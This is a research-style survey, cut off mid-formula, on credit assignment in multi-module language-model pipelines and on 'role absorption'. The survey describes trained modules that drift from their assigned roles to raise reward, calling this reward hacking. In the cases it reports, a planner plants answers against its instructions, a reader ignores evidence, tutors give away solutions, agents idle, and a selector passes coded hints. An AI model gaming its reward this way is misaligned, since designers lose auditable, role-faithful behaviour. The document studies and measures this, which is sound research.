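# Counterfactual credit for each module as a defence against role absorption in AI pipelines

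## AI pipelines trained on a single reward

An AI pipeline passes a task through several modules. A module is a component, usually a language model with its own prompt, that reads text from other modules and writes text for them. Its role is the job the designer assigned to it, including what it should leave to other modules. Researchers also call these pipelines compound systems, language-model programs or multi-agent systems, and often call a module an agent.

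In a pipeline of two modules, a planner and a solver, the planner might split the question "Who was president of France when the Eiffel Tower opened?" into "In what year did the Eiffel Tower open?" and "Who was president of France in that year?" The solver answers 1889, then Sadi Carnot, and returns the second answer as the system's output. The planner may well be able to name Carnot itself, but its role is to leave answering to the solver. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) built such a pipeline from a 7-billion-parameter planner, which was also given passages containing the relevant facts, and a half-billion-parameter solver. They chose this mismatch because in practice a capable model often plans while a small one carries out the steps.

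### Why designers divide the work

One reason to divide a question among modules is speed. "Which is older, the Eiffel Tower or the Brooklyn Bridge?" splits into two independent questions that two solvers can work on at the same time. Dividing the work can also lower the cost, because a small, cheap model can handle each piece if the planner has split the question well. Another reason is that answers can be based on sources. In a retrieval pipeline, one module writes a search query, a search engine fetches passages, and a reader module answers from those passages instead of from what it memorised in training, so its answers stay current when someone updates the documents. Separate steps also leave a record. A person who doubts the answer "Sadi Carnot" can check the sub-questions to see whether the year or the name went wrong.

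Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, add an engineering reason for dividing a pipeline into modules. In the programs they study, a module passes on only a defined output, such as a search query, without its reasoning. Each module therefore works from a short prompt, and developers can test it alone. A single model that appends every step to one growing transcript has neither advantage.

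Some of these systems are large. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot trained a coordinating module for Kimi K2.5 that can start up to 100 sub-agents and coordinate up to 1,500 steps.

All of these reasons concern how the system reaches its answer. A check on whether the answer is correct registers none of them.

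### Learning from a final score

To improve a model with reinforcement learning, the trainer runs the system many times on practice questions. Each run is called a rollout, as is a run of only the part of a pipeline after a chosen point. A checker gives the final output a single number, the terminal reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trainer then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens (word fragments) in high-scoring runs more likely.

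Training on a single reward works very well for a single model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step. Simple rules scored only the final answer and its format, not the reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

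The rule behind such training is the policy gradient. In the form that Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give for language models, it reads

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

Here $x$ is a question from the set of practice questions $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is the complete response, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The model's policy, $\pi_\theta$, gives the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that the model responds to $x$ with $y$. $R(x,y)$ is the terminal reward, $J(\theta)$ is the model's average reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over questions and responses. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ of a quantity is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. The trainer samples responses,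 finds the direction that makes each one more likely, and moves the weights along that direction in proportion to the reward.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token gets the same multiplier $R$. Training on one correct answer therefore reinforces a pointless sentence as much as the step that led to the answer. Their total reinforcement differs only over many samples, because the useful step, unlike the pointless sentence, appears more often in correct answers than in incorrect ones.

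### Advantage and baseline

Raw rewards are a poor multiplier for training updates because, if every response earns between 0.8 and 1, training pushes all of them up and the better ones only slightly harder. It is better to use an action's advantage, which is the difference between how well it did and a reference value. In the standard definition, the advantage of an action $a$ in a situation $s$ is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking $a$ in $s$ and $V(s)$ is the expected reward in $s$ before any choice. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

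The reference value that the trainer subtracts is the baseline, $b$. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the response $y$. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) has the proof for a single token, and it takes the same two lines for a whole response:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

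$$= b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their sum has no gradient.

A baseline changes only the noise in the updates. Suppose a model has two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0.8, and picks each half the time. A single weight $\theta$ sets the probability of the better response, $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the log-probability is then $+0.5$ for the better response and $-0.5$ for the worse one. Without a baseline, a single sample gives an update of $+0.5$ or $-0.4$. The average is $0.05$, which is correct, but half of all samples move $\theta$ in the wrong direction. With a baseline of 0.9, the updates are $0.1 \times 0.5$ and $-0.1 \times -0.5$, which both equal $0.05$, so no noise remains.

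In a pipeline, the condition on $b$ needs more care because one module's output affects what the next one writes. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves the identity for one agent among several. An agent's baseline may be random and may use what other agents wrote, provided that its expected value, given everything the agent had read, does not depend on what the agent then writes. The solver's baseline can therefore depend on the planner's sub-questions, which were written before the solver began, but the planner's baseline cannot in general depend on the solver's reply, because the planner's text influenced that reply. Breaking this condition can change what the training optimises.

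### Comparing runs in groups

The baseline has to come from somewhere. Older methods trained a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the expected reward at each token. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. The trainer samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question, scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and uses the group's average as the baseline:

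$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Every token of response $i$ gets the advantage $\hat{A}_i$. If one response out of four is correct, it gets about $+1.73$ and the other three get about $-0.58$ each. If all four are correct, none stands out and the rewards push the weights nowhere. Strictly, the average includes the response's own reward and so breaks the condition on $b$, but Han and Hu show that for the version without the division this only shrinks the gradient by the constant factor $(G-1)/G$. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls GRPO a natural default wherever an automatic checker scores finished answers.

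*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the multi-agent version, MAGRPO. A group now consists of $G$ joint attempts by the whole team, and each attempt gets one joint reward. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from it, without dividing by the standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every agent in that attempt. Each agent then updates its own weights on its own text. Giving every module the same terminal reward is called shared reward. In one test, two models with 3 billion parameters each wrote Python programs together without seeing each other's work. One wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function. On problems suited to cooperation, their programs passed 71.2% of the unit tests after training, compared with 40.1% before training and 66.7% for a single trained model with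 7 billion parameters.

Training largely determined how the two agents shared the work. In some cases the helper function contained the core logic and the main agent added a backup, and in others the main agent broke the problem up and handed out the parts. Liu and colleagues count this freedom as a strength of the joint reward, since nobody has to design a separate reward for each agent. That holds if the designer has no particular division in mind, but even here the reward had to include a bonus for programs in which the main function used the helper properly.

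In a planner–solver pipeline, the solver reads different sub-questions in different runs, but GRPO assumes that all responses in a group answer the same prompt. *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that plain group comparison ignores this difference. Ziems and colleagues accept the mismatch and group calls by module and position in the run, so that all second calls to the solver form one group. They give each call the score of the whole run it came from. This raised performance by 7% on average over the untrained models on three tasks. However, a solver that happens to receive easy sub-questions still gets a high advantage for what the planner did.

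### One score, several modules

That is an instance of the credit assignment problem, the problem of dividing credit among modules when their joint result gets a single score. Shared reward doesn't solve it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the problem for a pair of agents called Thinker and Solver, which both receive the same signal even if one of them contributed little or did harm. A planner is rewarded for a useless plan whenever the solver succeeds anyway, and penalised for a good plan whenever the solver makes a mistake.

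Shared reward nonetheless gives each module the correct gradient on average. The probability of a whole run is the probability of the planner's text times the probability of the solver's text given the planner's. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only one term contains the planner's weights. The planner's gradient is therefore the terminal reward times the gradient of its own log-probability, which is what shared reward supplies. However, Ben-Gal and Tong point out that each agent's update also includes random variation from all the other agents.

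If the solver succeeds 60% of the time with a good plan and 40% of the time with a poor one, and a group holds four runs with each kind of plan, the poor plans will collect more reward by luck in about 17% of such groups and tie with the good ones in about another 23%. Larger groups reduce this problem but require more runs. Longer pipelines make it worse. Zhang argues that when many decisions share one terminal reward, the signal for any single decision gets harder to tell from noise as the run grows.

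Ben-Gal and Tong prove that no one can work out each module's contribution from the scores alone. For example, two modules might each output heads or tails at random. In one system the reward is 1 when the first module says heads, and in another it is 1 when the second does. Both systems get a reward of 1 half the time, so their scores look alike, even though the first module affects the reward only in the first system. Telling the systems apart requires records that pair each score with each module's output. Research on using such records for teams of language models is at an early stage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in reinforcement learning for language models, covers 69 papers, 6 of which concern several agents.

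Noise is only part of the difficulty. Shared reward estimates the gradient of the terminal reward, which has no term for whether each module keeps to its role. If the planner writes "Was Sadi Carnot president of France when the Eiffel Tower opened?", the solver only needs to copy the name, and with a weak solver the score goes up. This is role absorption, one module doing the work of another, and a trainer with a noiseless estimate of the gradient would still reinforce it. A planner might thus take over the solver's job because the trainer credited the wrong module, or because taking it over earns more reward.

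A natural response is to stop giving every module the same reward. Counterfactual credit rewards a module by comparing what happened with what would have happened if that module had acted differently or been absent. Difference rewards, counterfactual baselines and Shapley values are three ways of making this comparison, and all predate language models. Each measures what a module contributed to the score, but the designer of a pipeline wants to measure only what it contributed through its assigned role, so the question is whether each module can be rewarded for that contribution alone.

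## What role absorption is

One module absorbs another's role when it regularly does work the designer assigned to the other, the other module's work stops affecting the output, and the terminal reward holds or rises. For example, if a planner includes the answer, Sadi Carnot, in its sub-question, a designer can check whether the solver still makes a difference by replacing it with a few lines of code that copy out the name. If the score barely changes, the solver has become redundant.

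The condition on the reward separates absorption from ordinary failure. If a planner takes over answering and gets more answers wrong, the reward falls, and further training will tend to undo the change. If the reward holds or rises, further training leaves the change in place or reinforces it.

Absorption comes in degrees. In an example from Cao and colleagues, the question is which county borders the one containing Imperial, Texas. The planner's first sub-question is where Imperial is, but its next two already name Pecos County. The planner has therefore done the solver's first step, but the solver still has to find the neighbouring county.

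The definition is about work, so banning certain words does not rule out absorption. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) had one model play a planner, an executor and a reviewer on competition mathematics. In one condition, the planner had to fill in a form with no field for an answer. No planner then stated a final answer in the first round, but the planner could still do the calculation inside its plan. A model that judged a sample of these rounds found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of them, depending on which model played all three roles.

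### Hard cases

Suppose the planner writes, "In what year did the Eiffel Tower open? It was the centrepiece of a world's fair." The solver gets help but still has to find the year. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) gives a usable test for telling help from takeover by AI tutors, which are meant to leave the solving to the student. A tutor hands over the solution if it states the answer or reduces the remaining work "to a triviality". By this test, the world's fair hint is help, but asking "Did the Eiffel Tower open in 1889?" hands over the solution. The copying program gives the same result, since it could extract a year only from the second question.

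Absorption has also been measured in tutoring. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor model on conversations with a student model whose weights stayed fixed. In one version, the tutor's reward depended only on how often the student solved the problem afterwards, with the tutor's words still in view. Before training, the tutor gave away the solution in 29.3% of conversations and raised the student's success rate by 11.3 percentage points. After training, it gave away the solution in 89.5% and raised the success rate by 36.2 points.

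Macina and colleagues changed the test so that the tutor would gain nothing by telling the student the solution. The student had to solve a new variant of the problem and could see only its own side of the conversation. A tutor trained this way still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% when training also penalised conversations that contained factual errors or a giveaway. The student's gains were almost the same in both versions, at 0.23 and 0.25 of the possible improvement. The comparison used only one training run per version with a 4-billion-parameter model, but it suggests that absorption can persist without extra reward if it isn't penalised.

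A solver that corrects a bad plan is harder to classify. Suppose the original question is about who was president in 1889, but the planner writes 1899 in its plan. If the solver can see the original question and answers for 1889, it has done part of the planner's work. This is a repair if the plans are usually good and the solver usually follows them, but it is absorption if the solver generally ignores plans. A designer could test for this by giving the solver a plan written for a different question.

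Whether a reader breaks its role by even occasionally correcting the retrieved passages depends on what the designer asked for. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a method that trains a reader to fall back on its memory when the passages are wrong. On a test with misleading passages, this reader answered 37.3% of questions correctly, against 19.7% for one trained with ordinary GRPO. A company that wants its documents to overrule the model's memory would regard the same behaviour as a fault, so measuring the reader can't settle whether it has broken its role unless that role is stated.

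Role absorption is a fault only when the designer still wants the modules to have separate roles, and sometimes the designer would be glad to merge them. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, searched for the best prompts for a planner, an executor and a critic, all played by one 7-billion-parameter model with fixed weights. They allowed the team the same total number of model calls during the search as a single agent. The search ended with empty prompts for the planner and the critic. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference well within chance, but the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The executor was doing all the useful work, so merging the modules would save money and leave no separate role to absorb.

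### Role drift and its relatives

Absorption is one form of role drift, Cao and colleagues' term for a failure in which a module departs from its assigned role while the system's accuracy holds or improves. A reader module that guesses instead of consulting its passage has also drifted, but this is not absorption because no module has taken over the work of finding the facts.

Their formal definition compares the same model under two prompts. One states the role and the other is neutral:

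$$u(h,v) = \log p(v \mid h, s_r) - \log p(v \mid h, s_0).$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability for the next token $v$ after the text $h$, $s_r$ is the role prompt and $s_0$ is the neutral prompt. If the role prompt makes a token four times as likely as the neutral prompt does, $u = \log 4$. Cao and colleagues call $u$ the role utility and define role drift as a change in $u$ during training, excluding any shift that is the same for every token.

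This definition needs no task-specific test, but it can conflict with the module's visible behaviour. Before training, their planner put answers into 13% of its sub-questions under the role prompt and 21% under the neutral one. If planting an answer were a single choice, the role prompt would multiply the odds of it by about 0.56. If training then raised the neutral rate to 80% and the multiplier stayed the same, the rate under the role prompt would be about 69%. The planner would then be putting answers into most of its sub-questions, even though the role prompt's effect on the odds had not changed.

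Tests of behaviour are therefore better evidence of role fidelity, the degree to which a module's behaviour matches its role, but they have to suit the role. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, studied ChatDev, a system whose agents play company officers and write software together. Fine-tuning two agents on well-behaved conversations cut the share of test cases in which one overstepped its role from 46.4% to 10.6%. A score based on how closely each agent's text resembled its role description barely changed, from 0.533 to 0.521. The agents overstepped in 46.4% of cases before any of this training, so only a comparison of a module before and after training can show that the training caused it to drift.

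Cao and colleagues describe role drift as a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the trainer wanted. In most reward hacking the output is bad, so a stricter check would catch it. After role drift, however, the final answer may be correct, so even a perfect answer checker would miss the problem. Cao and colleagues also compare role drift to shortcut learning, as when an image classifier recognises cows by the grass behind them. The classifier's shortcut comes from an accidental pattern in the data, whereas a planner can take its shortcut only because another module runs after it.

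Researchers found an early form of role absorption in much simpler systems. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) examines a set-up in which one model selects a few words from a text and another uses only those words to predict a label, such as whether a beer review is positive. The selected words should explain the prediction, but both models are trained to make the prediction accurate. The selector can therefore work out the label itself and signal it by a code, such as picking the first word of a negative review and the last word of a positive one. The paper calls this degeneration. Searching the selected words for the label would find nothing. A planner could in principle pass answers to a solver in the same way.

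### The decomposer and the solver

The clearest measurements of absorption in a language-model pipeline come from Cao and colleagues, who paired a large planner, called a decomposer, with a much smaller solver. Both are versions of the open model Qwen2.5. The questions come from MuSiQue, a collection in which each answer depends on a chain of facts. The decomposer's instructions are to write two to four sub-questions, using "#1" wherever it needs the answer to the first. Its prompt includes "What is the population of #1?" as a good example and "What is the population of Nepal?" as a bad one.

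Cao and colleagues trained the pipeline on the terminal reward alone, using REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with a baseline from groups of four runs. Each trainable module had its own adapter, a small set of added weights, so updating one module did not change another. They trained for ten epochs (passes through the training questions) and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

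Accuracy on 200 test questions rose from about 0.24 to 0.550, while the share of sub-questions containing an answer rose from 0.14 to about 0.60. The share's rise was mostly abrupt, and it tripled in a single epoch after epoch 4. In every seed, the share grew by a factor of two to five. Training seems to have led to the shortcut and then reinforced it quickly, even though the prompt explicitly prohibited it. The weight updates fit this account. The cosine similarity between successive updates (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) rose from 0.23 to 0.55 by about epoch 4 or 5, then fell.

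The shortcut raised the reward because the weak solver often failed on an abstract sub-question but could copy a name. The decomposer took these names from the passages it had received, not from memory. When the researchers removed the passages, accuracy fell to 0.050. Because the gain in reward was real, better credit estimates alone would not have discouraged absorption here.

A planted answer can be the answer to an intermediate step, as the Pecos County example shows, so 0.60 is not the share of questions that the decomposer solved outright. The measure also would not detect a coded hint like those in the beer reviews.

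Joint training does not always make one module redundant. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), a planning agent and a tool-using agent trained together on a path-planning task until they succeeded 96% of the time. Swapping the two trained models cut success to 6%. The agents had learned different skills, but the swap does not show that each kept to its assigned job. Cao and colleagues' decomposer and solver would presumably also fail if swapped.

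### How much of the gain depended on planted answers

Cao and colleagues trained the pipeline again with Role Anchor, a penalty on changes in the role prompt's effect. The share of sub-questions containing an answer stayed at 0.143, and accuracy reached only 0.297. On 200 questions, that is about 11 more correct answers than before training, versus 62 more without the penalty. They report that the penalty removed 86% of the accuracy gain, plus or minus 19 percentage points across seeds.

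The average accuracies give a slightly lower figure:

$$1 - \frac{0.297 - 0.240}{0.550 - 0.240} \approx 0.82.$$

The two differ because the 86% is an average of the percentages from the separate seeds, which gives a seed with a small gain as much weight as one with a large gain. Suppose one seed gains 0.20 without the penalty and nothing with it, and another gains 0.40 without it and 0.12 with it. Their losses are 100% and 70%, which average 85%, but together they lose 0.48 out of 0.60, or 80%.

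Neither figure exactly measures the share of the gain that came from planted answers, because the penalty may also have prevented some legitimate learning. Cao and colleagues' trials of different penalty strengths suggest that it did, since intermediate strengths gave lower accuracy than the strongest one even though they left more planted answers in place. In those trials, accuracy at the strength used for the main result was 0.35 instead of 0.297, which would reduce the lost share to about 65%, still most of the gain. The result also comes from an unusually lopsided pair of models, which the researchers chose partly because a weak solver increases the pressure to drift. A stronger solver would leave more room for the decomposer to improve by asking better questions.

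### The reader and its passages

Cao and colleagues' other pipeline answers yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA, a Wikipedia-based question set. One module writes a search query, a fixed search program fetches a passage, and a reader answers. The query writer and the reader are both 3-billion-parameter models. The reader is prompted to answer from the passages and to say so if they do not support an answer. After three epochs of fine-tuning on examples, training followed the same method with groups of eight runs.

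Two probes measured whether the reader kept to this role. The evidence-swap probe replaced the passage with one that implied the opposite answer. One question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The original passage put both in California, and the altered one put Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a reader that follows its evidence should change its answer from yes to no. The random-passage probe substituted an unrelated passage, so a reader that keeps to its role should decline to answer.

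Before reinforcement learning, the reader gave the answer implied by the swapped passage in 86% of cases. Afterwards it did so in 58.9% of cases according to the paper's results table for epoch 9, or 54% according to its text. A reader that ignored the passages would score 50.6%. The original model scored 65.9% before fine-tuning, so training on the terminal reward removed all of the gain from fine-tuning. However, in the separate trials of penalty strength, the reader trained without a penalty still scored about 75%, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

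When given an unrelated passage, the trained reader still answered correctly 18.7% of the time, compared with 3.0% for a reader trained with the penalty. Cao and colleagues conclude that the unpenalised reader had learned to answer from memory. But the original model had scored 20.5% on this probe, so it is doubtful that reinforcement learning created this behaviour.

The evidence-swap score also has more than one explanation. A reader with perfect recall that ignored the passage would keep giving the original answer and score zero. A score of 58.9% could come from a reader that follows the passage 59% of the time and otherwise recalls the true fact, or from one that follows it less than 20% of the time and otherwise guesses. In the first case, the reader has partly absorbed the search modules' job of supplying facts. In the second, it has drifted and no module is doing that job. Guessing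 is plausible because the trained reader's ordinary accuracy was only 0.447, worse than a coin toss on yes-or-no questions. A reader that often declines to answer can raise such a score by declining less.

A medical system shows a similar pattern more clearly. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained one model to search medical sources, answer a question and cite evidence. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims without a supporting citation also rose, from 16.5% to 31.8%. When they withheld credit for a correct answer unless its citations supported its claims, and added smaller rewards for good searching, that share fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%. The system could therefore reach the same accuracy without the additional unsupported claims, whereas the decomposer pipeline could not have reached its accuracy without the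 planted answers.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) found related behaviour in search agents trained on outcomes alone. The agents often issued another query without reasoning about what they had just retrieved. The paper did not compare them with their untrained versions, so it cannot show that the training caused this behaviour.

### Whether accuracy is enough

If a pipeline answers more questions correctly, a user may not care which module did the work. Yang and colleagues' experiments give this objection some support. When they removed the role instructions, all three agents stated their own final answers in at least 85% of first rounds, compared with at most 12% when the roles were in place. The accuracy of the team's first submitted answer did not fall for any of the three models tested, and for one it rose by 5 percentage points.

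The team without roles also recovered better from a wrong first answer when an outside checker offered feedback. With gemma-4, it eventually corrected 61% of these failures, against 22% for the team with roles. The gap arose mainly because the reviewer in the team with roles often refused to submit an answer, so the team received less feedback, and not because the work was divided. When the researchers kept the roles but forced a submission in every round, recovery rose from 20% to 61% on a subset of the problems. Absorption also had little downside for these teams, since the same model played every role and there was no cheaper module to take over some of the work.

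Cao and colleagues reply that one reason designers divide the work is to keep the system's behaviour correct when the documents change. The evidence-swap probe imitates such a change, and the reader trained on accuracy alone scored 58.9% on it, while the reader held to its role scored 86.9%. That is a large loss for anyone who expects to update the documents, whether the reader was recalling or guessing. The argument is weaker for the decomposer, which copied its answers from the passages and would presumably copy new ones after an update.

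Cao and colleagues argue that role absorption also prevents parallel work, because several solvers cannot share a job that the decomposer has already done. They are right about cost, since the large model is doing work that the designer meant to give to a small one. Their argument is less convincing about speed, because a sub-question containing "#1" has to wait for an earlier answer, while one that already names Pecos County can start at once.

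Auditing is a stronger reason to keep the roles apart. When the decomposer writes "Pecos County" into a sub-question, someone checking the record cannot see which step established that this was the right county. In medicine, being unable to check a step like this could cause harm. Chen and colleagues describe a system that recommends the right drug but credits it with a 38% reduction in cardiovascular events when the trial found 14%. A doctor who believed the larger figure might monitor the patient less closely, yet the case would count as a success if only the recommendation were scored.

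For some products none of these reasons will apply, and the designer can reasonably accept absorption. It is still worth detecting, because a solver that only copies costs money to run. The designer could test whether the larger model does as well alone.

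## Free-riding and collapse onto one agent

A module free-rides when it contributes little to the output but still earns the reward for the team's success. Shared reward makes this easy. If the planner writes the answer into its sub-question and the solver sends back a blank line, a correct result still earns both a reward of 1. Free-riding is the usual reason given for rewarding each module by its contribution. It often accompanies role absorption, since a solver with nothing left to do free-rides, but it can also occur alone. A reviewer that approves every draft, good or bad, free-rides even though no other module has taken over the reviewing.

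Zhang treats free-riding as the language-model version of the older lazy-agent problem. Sunehag and colleagues named that problem in a 2018 paper on value-decomposition networks, which they trained to play small cooperative games for a joint reward. One agent would learn something useful, and the other would then learn to keep out of the way because its clumsy early attempts lowered the team's score. They addressed this by learning the team's expected reward as a sum with one term per agent, so that each agent could learn from its own term.

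### Two causes

A module may stop contributing because of an estimation error, where the training updates credit it for work it did not do, even though the team would score higher if it did its part. The other possible cause is a true incentive, meaning that the team scores higher when one module does everything. More accurate credit can fix only the estimation error. Cao and colleagues' decomposer had a true incentive, because planting answers raised the pipeline's accuracy.

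Undeserved reward alone does not teach a module to idle. Suppose runs succeed 60% of the time whether the solver writes a full reply or a blank. Both are rewarded equally often, so once the trainer subtracts the baseline, training favours neither on average. The risk arises when a full reply would help slightly, because noise can hide the difference and let the module drift into idling. More runs reduce noise, but they do not remove a bias, which shifts the updates in the same direction in every batch.

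A module's incentive to take over another's job may also be real but temporary. While the solver is still bad at its job, the planner gets more reward by doing that job itself, even if each module's contribution is estimated perfectly. The team might still do better eventually if the solver got more practice. Sunehag and colleagues' second agent was in the solver's position.

Experiments can distinguish these cases. A designer can replace the idle module in the trained pipeline with a working version, perhaps from earlier in training, and leave everything else unchanged. If the terminal reward rises, idling was lowering the team's reward and the training signal did not reflect it. If the reward stays the same or falls, there is no incentive for the module to work, at least given how the other modules now behave. Testing whether this is temporary requires a new training run that keeps the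 module active, then a comparison of the final rewards. It also helps to train one model alone with as much computation as the team uses, because if it does equally well, the other modules add little. All these comparisons should use the reward from training, since a module that improves accuracy can still lower a reward that penalises time.

### Lazy agents in ReMA

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns on mathematics problems. A meta-thinking agent plans and checks progress, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. Both are the same model with different prompts, and every turn in a run gets the same advantage, based on the final answer.

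After training, the reasoning agent often sent back blanks or summarised what the meta-thinking agent had just written. To measure how much each agent mattered, the researchers blocked the model's attention to all the tokens of one step, so that it could not draw on them directly, and compared its predictions for the next step with and without the block. They measured influence as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero when the two are identical.

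In the untrained system, both agents had substantial influence. During training of a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell steadily towards zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. Influence is more ambiguous evidence of free-riding than the blank replies, because it measures whether a step changes what comes next, not whether the change helps. A misleading calculation would score high, while a correct one would score low if the other agent could have predicted it.

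Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a detail of the training objective, which divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the run to keep long runs from dominating. Suppose a blank reply leads to a run of 2 turns and a real calculation leads to a run of 4. If both runs are correct, with an advantage of $+1$, the blank gets a weight of $1/2$ and the calculation $1/4$. In general, for two continuations with the same final reward,

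$$\frac{\lVert g_{\text{short}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{long}} \rVert} = \frac{1}{\kappa} \cdot \frac{T_{\text{long}}}{T_{\text{short}}},$$

where $g$ is the update from the turn in question, $T$ is the number of turns and $\kappa$ is the size of the long run's update relative to the short run's before the division. The shorter run has the larger update whenever $\kappa < T_{\text{long}}/T_{\text{short}}$. Early in training, the runs with lazy replies did have fewer turns.

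This explanation is incomplete because the formula gives the size of an update, while its direction depends on the advantage. If both runs fail, with an advantage of $-1$, the blank also gets twice the penalty. The paper's claim that the shorter run gets the smaller penalty contradicts its own formula. The division therefore favours blanks at points where runs usually beat the group's average, such as after a good plan, and discourages them where runs usually fall short. These effects at least partly cancel.

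The remedy, called Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two signals to the advantage, each with a weight of 0.1. The first rewards a step for its influence on the next one. The trainer deletes the step from the record, checks how the deletion changes the probability of the next step, and averages the result over steps with nearly the same meaning in other runs. Dr. MAMR also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier replies and start again, because more active agents have longer exchanges, in which an early mistake can mislead that agent. The second signal rewards a restart if discarding the replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

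The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| System | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, untrained | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| One agent, trained with GRPO | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Two agents, trained with Dr. MAMR | 58.43 | 62.49 |

The team with two active agents scored highest, so idling was not the best way to earn reward. Part of its lead may come from the restart option, which also required some supervised training on expert examples. Stronger evidence comes from removing only the influence signal, which lowered the 7B team's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 52.34% to 45.31%, below the single agent's 48.60%. The influence signal does not reward correct answers, so adding it should not have raised accuracy if the reward had truly favoured idling. An estimation error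 explains the idling better, although the division by turns may not be its main source.

The harm from laziness itself is less clear. On MATH500, ReMA training lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems out of 500. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised it to 75.6%.

### Orchestrators that stop delegating

In some systems an orchestrator decides during the run which subtasks to create and hands them to sub-agents. It can make all the sub-agents redundant by never calling them. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) calls this serial collapse, where the orchestrator settles into working alone, one step at a time, although it could run sub-agents in parallel. Moonshot, the company behind the model, describes it as a common failure in Kimi's launch post.

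Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The sub-agents were frozen copies of the model from an intermediate stage of training, and the trainer treated their reports as outside information, much like search results. The Kimi Team say they did this because training everything together was liable to be unstable and because the final score could not show which sub-agents deserved credit.

Frozen sub-agents cannot learn to idle, but the orchestrator can still learn to do their work. To prevent that, Moonshot used a reward with three terms:

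$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the result. The orchestrator also receives $r_{\text{parallel}}$ for starting sub-agents and $r_{\text{finish}}$ for the subtasks they complete. Tying $r_{\text{finish}}$ to completion makes needless delegation less rewarding. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result. The bonuses are meant to keep the orchestrator delegating until it is good enough for delegation to improve the result, so they address a temporary incentive not to delegate.

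Moonshot also changed the lasting incentive by limiting what it calls critical steps:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i} \Big).$$

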